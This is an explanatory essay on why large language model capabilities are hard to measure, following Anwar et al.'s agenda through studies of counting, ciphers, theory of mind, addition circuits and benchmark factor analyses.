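# Why the capabilities of large language models are hard to estimate and understand: the argument of Anwar et al.

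## What is the argument, and how do models' abilities differ from people's?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a huge body of writing, most of it from the internet, and then train it further to follow instructions. They don't specify the model's abilities in advance, but learn what it can do after training, largely by testing it.

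How much such tests can establish matters for safety. In April 2024, some forty researchers, with Usman Anwar of the University of Cambridge as first author, released a research agenda titled *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. A revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. The paper lists 18 problems that it calls foundational, meaning that safety would be very hard to assure without solving them (Anwar et al., 2024). One is that the models' capabilities are difficult to estimate and understand.

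Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually an average, such as the percentage of right answers. This score depends on the tester's choices as well as the model. The tester writes the prompt, the text that the model receives, and a better prompt can raise the score. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples picked for the purpose. Prompting and fine-tuning are both forms of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. In practice, a model is often used with additions such as a place to run code, an external memory, or a second model that comments on its work. Anwar and colleagues call these additions scaffolding.

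Anwar et al. argue that the harm a system could do depends on its general abilities. A more capable system can do more damage if its aims are wrong, and a safe system also needs certain abilities, such as noticing that a request is ambiguous. But a test records only what the system did on the inputs that somebody happened to choose. Its general abilities have to be inferred from those results, and Anwar et al. hold that nobody has yet established a sound basis for that inference.

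A test predicts fairly well what a person can do in other settings. Someone who passes a driving test in one town can generally drive in the next. The agenda gives four reasons why models are different. First, their capabilities seem to have a different "shape" from human ones, and this is the reason that undermines the comparison with the driving test. Second, researchers have no agreed concept of a capability. Third, they have no reliable way to measure how general-purpose a model is. Fourth, nobody quite knows how to account for scaffolding, or how to tell whether a prompt has revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

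### What "shape" means

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that "shape" is an informal word. They use it to mean that two systems can have the same average score but work by different mechanisms and fail on different inputs. Their oldest example comes from computer vision, where changing an image too slightly for a person to see can make a neural network misread it.

Even two language models with similar average scores can fail on different inputs. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, each asking for the number of items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15. On lists of common English words, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 43% right, and a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on output from its own R1 model got 45%. But on lists of 10 to 15 items, across all the kinds of list in the test,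 the DeepSeek model did 39 percentage points better when the number of items was even than when it was odd, while Llama did 24 points worse when the number was even.

The models also differed internally. When a model answered wrongly, a simple statistical readout of its internal state could still recover the true count 85 to 96% of the time, so in most cases the information was present in the model but didn't reach the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to repair this by rescaling the output of one late layer. This corrected 20 to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models, but about 5% in Google's Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same odd-to-even mistake. These are fairly old models, and the experiment compares them with each other rather than with people. Still, if two networks of the same general design can reach similar scores in such different ways, there is little reason to expect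 a network and a person to reach them in the same way.

### Counting

Anwar and colleagues' main example from language models is also about counting. It comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, who start from the job that training gives a model, namely predicting likely text, and ask what habits the job would leave behind. They put it in terms of Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect maximising

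P(input | output) × P(output).

The prediction is that a model will count better when the right answer is a number that is common in ordinary writing. Counting has one right answer, so with exact estimates P(input | output) would be zero for every wrong answer, and a number's frequency in writing wouldn't matter. A trained network's estimates are never exact, so some wrong answers keep a little probability, and P(output) raises the probability of the more common ones.

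To test it, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, with 30 lists of each length, and measured how often each number appears in a large sample of web text. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a correlation of 0.84 with the number's frequency and 0.70 with its size. Because small numbers also tend to be common, they then compared accuracy on numbers at least twice as common as their close neighbours with accuracy on the numbers one or two away. This kept the average size the same, and both models still did much better on the common numbers. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29.

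The claim is only that some cases are harder for a model than others, not that models cannot count. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) say this explicitly in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version with five models.

From late 2024 developers released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count how often one letter occurs in a paragraph, with five attempts at each problem. GPT-4o succeeded on 15% of the problems and o1 on all of them. But o1 fell below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in passages of at least 2,000 words. It also still did better when the correct answer was a likely one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized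 for reasoning*, did not retest counting, but they found that on a simple cipher o1 decoded 92% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 47% when it was the least likely kind.

By 2026, models had little trouble counting short lists. *The Position Curse* (2026), which uses counting as a check before a harder task, reports that the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and larger versions counted lists of up to 20 items without error. Accuracy on longer lists depends heavily on whether the items differ from one another.

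Where models do differ from people, reasoning helps the models a lot. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered records through a text and asked models to count them. In short passages, the median model without reasoning was right every time with 3 records, 30% of the time with 10, and never with 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 groups of models. The researchers examined the internals of two models and found that a reasoning model goes to the records one at a time and writes each down, while a model that answers at once spreads its attention over all of them and gets an imprecise total. Errors can still build up when a model retrieves records one at a time. If each retrieval fails with probability γ, the chance of getting N records right is about (1 − γ)<sup>N</sup>, so a 2% failure rate over 20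 records brings accuracy down to about 67%. The failure rate rises as the text gets longer.

Reasoning does little to help the typical model count identical items. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models a row of repeated symbols and found the length up to which each model gives the exact count more often than not. The median limit was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, was almost perfect up to 317, but its accuracy then fell sharply over a narrow range of lengths. In 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, switching it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models write in) but left the median limit unchanged. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note helps only if the model can tie it back to a place in the text, and a row of identical symbols has nothing to distinguish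 one place from another.

This is weaker evidence of a difference from people than it first seems. Dai and Fan remark that a person with a pencil has no limit, but they tested no people, and they switched off the models' tools even though a pencil is also a tool. Somebody who had to count 300 identical letters by eye, without marking them, would probably lose their place too. The errors are better evidence than the limit. Some wrong answers are favourite round numbers, much as McCoy and colleagues would predict. Others are oddly precise. Past its limit, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors, and a person seems unlikely to drop a whole hundred yet get the last digit right.

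The agenda's example of counting to 83 is therefore no longer a fair illustration of what the best models get wrong. The broader point still holds for newer models, but they fail at longer lengths and make different errors.

### Learning a language from one book

The agenda's other example is the opposite case, something that models do far faster than people. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model has to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, using a grammar book and a few other materials. Google's Gemini 1.5 could learn to do this from the materials in its prompt, with no further training. Anwar and colleagues say a person might need several weeks.

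The model did learn quickly, but the example doesn't show what it learned. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences among the materials. We would expect a human student to use the grammar, but a model might translate fairly well by looking up words and imitating the sentence pairs. The translation score would not distinguish these two approaches. If the model did work that way, the example would be a good illustration of how different abilities can produce the same score, but a less impressive case of learning a language from a description of it.

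The benchmark is still in use, now often to test new ways of getting long documents into a model. *SIEVE* (2026), which tries to train such material into the model's parameters, prints no sample questions, to keep them from leaking. This precaution matters more here than in most tests because the comparison depends on Kalamang being new to the model, and each copy of the materials that reaches the web makes that less certain.

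### People and models on the same scales

In September 2026 analysts attempted a fuller profile than two tasks can give, using one statistical model to analyze both AI models and nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people up to committees of experts. They didn't use a single scale because most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and hardly better than chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. No single ranking can produce both patterns.

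The method assumes that every test-taker, human or machine, has four abilities, and that each benchmark draws on them in different proportions. A computer then searches for the abilities and proportions that best fit the known scores. The analysts named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

The best models did better than every human tier on "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning". On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, people with doctorates in the relevant field score 81% and the best model scores 95%. Able people from other fields score 22%, which is worse than guessing among four options. On the WMDP tests, which cover knowledge that could help someone make weapons, experts score 43% in chemistry and 61% in biology, while a model scores 81% and 88%. The best models had probably passed the average person but not the experts on "Fluid Intelligence",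 which is tested with abstract puzzles. They were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on "Agentic Capabilities", meaning long tasks with many steps. People did better than the models on "Legacy QA", a group of older question-answering tests.

That last result should be set aside because the tests behind it were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so it compares people with old systems. The other results need care too, because the analysts had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and their statistical model did not give a single answer until they added assumptions. Four of the ten final runs placed the human tiers differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on the puzzles and close to passing every human tier on the long tasks.

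The analysts assumed that an expert is at least as good as a generalist, and a generalist at least as good as an average person, on all four abilities. That is reasonable with so little data, but it rules out much of the unevenness that people might have, such as a specialist who is worse than average at visual puzzles. The science result is also narrower than its label suggests. Every model since 2023 that the analysts placed on that scale is above the human tiers, probably more because of how much a model can recall across a whole field than because of an ability to do research. The observation that started the exercise, that people and models do well on different tests, seems safe because the raw scores show it without any modelling.

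### Why unevenness makes models hard to predict

Such a profile is usually called "jagged". Jaggedness would matter much less if people could tell what a model can and cannot do. Anwar and colleagues think people mostly cannot, because they predict a model's behavior by imagining what a person with the same record would do next.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a person decodes a message with a shift of 13, we assume that the person knows the method and could also handle a shift of 12. That assumption would be wrong for GPT-4, which decoded at least half the messages correctly for the three shifts that are most common online, including 13, but under 3% for every other shift.

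A model can also fail on problems that are easier than ones it has solved. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they plainly can, since each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles did badly on the trivial versions, often by repeating steps from the harder solution. They did better when the same easy problem was put in an unfamiliar setting, with football fans changing teams, so their errors came at least partly from memory of the original. The newest models in that study, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are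 well over a year old, and current ones may do much better.

Anwar and colleagues go further and say that a model's behaviour can change "in arbitrary ways" from one input to another. That is probably too strong. McCoy and colleagues predicted where GPT-4 would make mistakes by considering how it was trained, and much the same prediction held for o1, though more weakly. Dai and Fan scanned nine models five times each around the point where counting fails, and that point hardly moved, with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of its value.

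But it is stable for one model and one way of asking. In Dai and Fan's test, one leading model counted up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Ait Hou and colleagues found that the larger Gemma 2 tends to turn odd numbers into even ones, while the smaller one does not. Careful tests of one model therefore give a developer only a rough guide to the next, and perhaps to the same model when the prompt is reworded.

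Anwar and colleagues warn against giving models exams written for people. Examiners need only a few dozen questions because students who answer those can usually answer the ones left out. Examiners know this from long experience of students, but it may not be true of a model.

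## What does it mean to say that a model has a capability?

Researchers usually judge whether a language model has an ability by choosing tasks that seem to need it, collecting examples into a benchmark, and crediting the model with the ability if it scores well. Anwar and colleagues object that the conclusion then depends on which examples the benchmark contains. When two groups choose different examples and reach different conclusions, they have no agreed rule for settling the disagreement. Opinion shifts when somebody publishes a surprising failure or finds a shortcut in the questions that explains the high scores.

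### The dispute over theory of mind

One of their examples is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models written versions of tests for children, and concluded that the best model did about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but cannot see inside. Asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

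Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed story details that should change the answer. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. The model did favour popcorn when the transparent-bag story ended with what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes, but an accidental double space in the prompt switched it back to chocolate.

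Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. The failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, so nobody should conclude that it has mastered 99% of multiplication.

But a failure can also come from some other missing ability. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, edited the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often missed the more basic point that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Kosinski also responded to the suspicion that models had memorised the tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

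Ullman's stories may have been in newer models' training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new ones on the same principles. Anthropic's Claude, with reasoning switched on, got full marks on ten and zero on the other four. DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini also got zero on those four, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got half marks on two of them. In all four, somebody moves an object while another character is out, and the object is in plain view when that character returns. Claude called one of them a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer, that the character would look in the old place. This looks much like the chameleon puzzle, where models repeated steps from a harder problem they had memorized.

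Whether Claude has a theory of mind depends on what we take that ability to be, so more test items would not settle the question. Claude's average score over the 14 stories suggests that it mostly has one. If revealing failures count for more than the average, it doesn't. If Pi and colleagues' diagnosis also applies to these stories, Claude may reason well about beliefs but badly about what people can see.

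### Absent, partly present or robustly present

Anwar and colleagues want a concept of capability that would let researchers make and check claims that a capability is completely absent from a model, partly present, or robustly present. Absence matters most for dangerous abilities, since a developer may have to show that a model cannot help somebody build a weapon. Robust presence matters for abilities that safety relies on. "Partly present" covers nearly everything else, including Claude's record on the 14 stories, and a developer learns very little from it unless somebody specifies which part is present.

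Anwar et al. sketch three ways to define a capability and don't claim to know which is best. Addition is a good test case for them because everyone agrees on what addition is.

### Addition over a set of inputs

The "domain" definition ties a capability to the inputs on which the model shows it:

f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g

Here g is the function that adds numbers correctly, f is the model, and A is a set of inputs. The formula means that the model's answers at least approximately match correct addition for every input in A. A model might satisfy it for two-digit numbers but not for ten-digit ones, which is a clear sense in which a model could be partly able to add.

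If A is small, a tester can check all of it. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a computer can run them all, at least for one wording of the question. But there are about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> ways to choose three ten-digit numbers, so the tester has to sample, and then argue that the model also does well on the sums left out. Anwar and colleagues suggest that this argument could come from learning theory, or from a proof that the model's behaviour holds throughout some region around each tested input. Such arguments generally work only if the model treats similar inputs similarly.

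Addition makes that hard, as Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found when they gave a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. It got about 86% of the digits right. The model writes its answer from the left, so it has to know what each column will receive as a carry before it has written the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" for each column,

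Φ = r<sub>1</sub>/10 + r<sub>2</sub>/100 + r<sub>3</sub>/1000 + …

where r<sub>1</sub> is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r<sub>2</sub> the total in the one after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

They hypothesize that the network forms a slightly noisy estimate of Φ and rounds that down instead of Φ itself. If so, errors should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, because a little noise can then move the estimate across it. The errors do cluster there. The noise that fits best has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which implies a wrong carry about 16% of the time when Φ is 1.05 and almost never when it is 1.5. The predicted error rates account for about 80% of the variation in how often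 the model is off by one.

This makes it hard to generalise from a sample, because changing one digit at the far right can move Φ from just under 1 to exactly 1. Two sums that look almost the same then need different carries, and the model is least reliable when Φ is close to 1. The set A on which Qwen3-4B adds well is therefore closer to "sums in which Φ is not close to 1 at any position" than to a range such as "numbers up to a million". This definition is usable because anyone can calculate Φ beforehand, but a tester would be unlikely to find it without a theory of how the model adds.

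The wording of a question is also part of the input. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Meta's Llama 3 8B the same multiplications in three formats. The model got 75% right when they were written as bare symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. Under the domain definition, these are different results for different sets of inputs. The definition does not determine whether the model has one ability that it uses unevenly or several abilities.

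### Addition inside the network

The "internal computations" definition identifies a capability with a circuit, a part of the network that does a particular job. A model can add if it contains a circuit that can add, even if that circuit is inactive on a given prompt. Anwar and colleagues see an advantage for safety in counting inactive circuits, because fine-tuning or an unusual prompt might activate one, and testing the model's ordinary answers would not reveal it beforehand.

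Naganna and colleagues looked for such a circuit in three Llama models, using problems with answers below 1,000. They replaced the activity of single neurons with activity from a different problem and measured how much this disturbed the answer. They used this to rank the neurons for each format, then selected those that ranked high in all three formats. When they set every other neuron in the later layers to its average activity, the model still added almost normally, as long as they had selected a few hundred neurons per layer. When they instead set only the shared neurons to their average activity, the model's performance fell quickly.

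In one experiment, Naganna and colleagues used addition problems that a model got right as code or as word problems but wrong in bare symbols. They copied the activity of about 50 neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the failures. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model has one circuit for all three formats, and that it fails when that circuit ends up in the wrong state.

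The repair is weaker evidence than the 97% makes it seem. Both runs contain the same sum, and the copied activity comes from the layers where the answer first becomes readable, so the copied neurons may already contain the finished answer. In that case, the repair would show only that the later layers can output an answer they receive, not that the model could have computed it from the failed prompt. The averaging experiments are better evidence for a shared circuit, though they did not alter the early layers or the attention mechanism, which moves information between words.

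It's also unclear what should count as a circuit that adds. The neurons in this study each respond to some pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and many of them together produce the sum. Other researchers find different mechanisms. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that models process numbers digit by digit, and lists rival accounts in which they place numbers on a helix or only match patterns of symbols. If specialists can't agree on how a network adds, failing to find an addition circuit would be weak evidence that there isn't one, since they may have searched for the wrong thing. They would have even less idea what to search for in the case of theory of mind.

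Where the method works, it can make "partly present" more specific. Wen and colleagues trained simple statistical readouts to recover the column total and the carry from Qwen3-4B's internal state. They combined the two into a corrected digit, then replaced each in turn with its true value. With the true carry and the model's own column total, 96% of digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they used the true column total and the model's own carry. So the model adds up a column well and estimates carries less well, which is much more useful to know than that it gets 86% of digits right.

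### Addition as a hidden variable

The "latent factors" definition ignores what happens inside any one model. It comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, and it needs scores from many models on many questions. The factors are unobserved variables that explain why some scores rise and fall together, like the four abilities in the comparison of models with people. In the simplest version, the score of model i on question j is roughly

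score<sub>ij</sub> ≈ λ<sub>j1</sub>θ<sub>i1</sub> + λ<sub>j2</sub>θ<sub>i2</sub> + …

where each θ is how much of some factor the model has, and each λ is how strongly the question depends on it. The capabilities are the factors. If models that add well also subtract well and handle word problems well, the analysis might yield a single arithmetic factor, with addition as one sign of it. Anwar and colleagues hope that factors like this could help predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried.

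However, a factor explains differences between models, so it cannot reflect what they all share. If every model in the sample adds two-digit numbers perfectly, their scores on those sums are identical, and no addition factor will appear. The same happens if every model fails. The definition is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a model lacks a capability, and the list of capabilities can change when someone adds new models to the sample.

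Anwar and colleagues warn that the factors may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a capability. An analyst's name for a factor, such as "arithmetic", might fit the three questions with the largest λ but not the rest, leaving developers with false beliefs about their models.

### Success by accident and failure without trying

All three definitions leave a practical problem for anyone who judges a model by its answers, because a model can answer correctly for the wrong reason or incorrectly while it was doing something else. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build their definition around this problem. They take it from a long-running philosophical debate about what it means to say that a person can do something. One old answer is that a person can do X if they would succeed if they tried.

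Harding and Sharadin reject a simpler definition, which they think most researchers hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. These conditions include the prompt and the method for picking each next word. But reliable success can be a coincidence. Someone could sort Ming vases from forgeries perfectly by setting aside the shabbier ones, if the forgeries in that collection all happened to be in worse condition. Harding and Sharadin instead say that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X. They describe a model whose output is directed at X as "trying" to do X, without claiming that models have intentions.

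To find out whether a model was trying, they propose a test with two parts. The output should change when somebody edits the prompt in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the edit makes no difference to the task. Their example is the sum 23 + 34, to which the model answers 57 each time:

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Write "plus" for "+" | Was the model adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
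| Asks for the sum | Answer changes | Answer stays at 57 | Yes |
| Tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum | Answer stays at 57 | Answer stays at 57 | No, it was repeating a number |
| Tells the model to output a random number from 50 to 60, then asks for the sum | Answer probably changes | Answer probably changes | No, it was picking at random |

The evaluator discards the answers that fail the test and measures how often the rest are correct. A model can pass the test with a wrong answer. If it answered 56, then 57 when 23 became 24, and still 56 when only the wording changed, it would probably be adding, but badly. Harding and Sharadin caution that the verdict becomes less reliable as the evaluator discards more answers.

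The test gives a clearer result for theory of mind than an average does. GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate" when Sam could not read the label, although that edit affects what Sam would believe. Adding an irrelevant double space also switched its answer from "popcorn" to "chocolate". Its original success on the popcorn story is therefore poor evidence that it was tracking Sam's beliefs. Its failures are likewise poor evidence that it would get beliefs wrong if it did track them.

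Harding and Sharadin admit several limits. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every condition, as may be true of "real" understanding of language and a very good feel for which words go together. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any edit to the text matters, so the evaluator has no harmless edit to try. Behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best, and they expect that researchers will sometimes have to look inside the model, which brings back the difficulties with circuits. Finally, suppose training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. As a possible repair, they suggest requiring that the model have some action realistically open to it by which it would do X.

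The evaluator also has to know beforehand which edits matter. This is obvious for addition, but for theory of mind it is nearly the same as the question in dispute, since making the bag transparent tests what a model infers about both sight and belief.

### What a test measures

Psychologists have long faced this difficulty, which they call the problem of construct validity. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the intended construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what construct validity requires.

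On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, the ability must really exist in the test-taker, and differences in the ability must cause the differences in scores. This account fits well with the search for circuits. Freiesleben accepts that work on how models add gives it some support, but thinks researchers are far from finding anything similar for reasoning. Anyone who held strictly to the causal account would have to stop talking about measuring such abilities in models. Freiesleben thinks that would be giving up too much, because people find the language useful for describing and predicting what models do.

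In the inferential account, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score, and they set aside the question of what exists. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help with saying what the ability is, which is the main thing in doubt for models.

He prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a network of expected relations to other abilities and to particular tasks. To measure reasoning, for example, a researcher might start with a psychological theory on which reasoning is used to continue number sequences and solve logic problems, is correlated with working memory, and is largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researcher then uses a separate benchmark for each task, takes a weighted average of the results as the reasoning score,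 and checks across many models whether the scores are related as the theory predicts. If they aren't, the researcher must revise the benchmarks or the theory. This method is more practical for models than for people, because it is easy to run one more benchmark on a model, while psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of tests.

The nomological account closely resembles the latent-factors definition, since both rely on correlations across many models. But factor analysis can begin with the scores and leave the analyst to name the resulting factors, while on the nomological account the researcher must define the ability before building the tests. This gives some protection against the meaningless factors that Anwar and colleagues worry about.

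But the protection depends on having a good theory, and Freiesleben recommends a theory of human abilities. He raises this objection himself and replies that the theory is the most mature one available, that researchers can revise it, and that it keeps words like "reasoning" close to what people take them to mean. The last point seems to be a reason against using the theory. If people expect a good reasoner to have a good working memory, the familiar word will mislead them about models that don't fit that pattern, and some studies do find models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben advises that when theory and scores conflict, researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but it also leads researchers to discount the evidence most likely to show that the human theory does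 not fit models.

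## Can generality be measured apart from skill at particular tasks?

Most tests of language models cover a single domain, such as mathematics, medicine or coding. Anwar and colleagues argue that these tests miss any ability that has no benchmark, and that nobody could write a benchmark for every combination of domains. Developers publish scores under headings like coding, common sense and long documents, but these headings mostly follow the existing benchmarks and have almost no theory behind them. A model could therefore be much more general-purpose than one would infer from its scores.

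One remedy in the agenda is to generate tests by a procedure, as in Skill-Mix. The tester draws a few skills at random from a list and asks the model for a short text that shows all of them. A list of 100 skills gives about 75 million sets of five, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on most of them. Anwar and colleagues also suggest comparing many models to see which abilities go together, and building a theory-based taxonomy of abilities, as psychologists have done for people. Research questions 12 and 16 to 20 in the agenda cover this kind of work.

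### How many abilities are in the scores?

The usual way to compare many models is factor analysis, the method behind the latent-factors definition of a capability. Principal component analysis is similar but does not account for variation specific to individual tests.

Researchers who tried to separate generality from skill at particular tasks got different results. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić (2023) found only one. Ilić and Gignac later analysed 591 models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in scores between models, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge (described in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

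In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied component analysis to models' benchmark scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

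### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also turns the scores into one number per model. The method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success from a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

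C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Adding 1 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so many sets of values would fit equally well. To select one set, they fixed the WinoGrande benchmark at D = 0 and α = 1.

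The table applies the formula to two models, with their estimated capabilities. The hard benchmark is invented for illustration.

| Model | C | Predicted score on WinoGrande (D = 0, α = 1) | Predicted score on a hard benchmark (D = 2.5, α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The same gap in capability produces a small difference in scores on the easy benchmark and a large difference on the hard one. This lets the index compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the published version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

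Ho and colleagues' capability estimates predict results other than the scores used to compute them. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need to do it. Ho and colleagues' estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%.

But the index measures overall strength, not breadth. A model that does fairly well on every benchmark can get much the same score as one that excels at half of them and does badly on the rest. Ho and colleagues know that a single number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and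 warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

### One deep ability, or everything at once?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single number works so well. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves a model's performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters when somebody gives a model a task that no developer had in mind. A high index is good evidence that the model can do the task in the deep world, but hardly any evidence in the contingent world.

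The weak second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were strong at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which explains the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

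To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions haven't leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A developer could run a more direct test by giving one of two identical models extra training in a single domain and seeing which of its other scores change.

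Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks and found that a common factor explained 90% of the variance, compared with typically 40 to 60% in people. Part of the 90% arises because later models are better at everything, and removing the trend with release date lowered it to 77%. Krakauer then compared models released close together. The common factor explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise.

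That would fit the contingent world, but it is based on only seven models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the ceiling, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which weakens correlations even without any specialisation. Krakauer's figure for the newest models, 64%, comes from four models and a smaller set of benchmarks. No second factor in any period passed a test against randomly shuffled data.

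Krakauer also reports that once the common factor is removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, and interprets this as a sign that models trade one skill for another. Most of the negative correlation results from the arithmetic of removing the factor. All five benchmarks have almost equal weight in it, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. The average correlation among the remainders must then be close to −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

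### What the factors leave out

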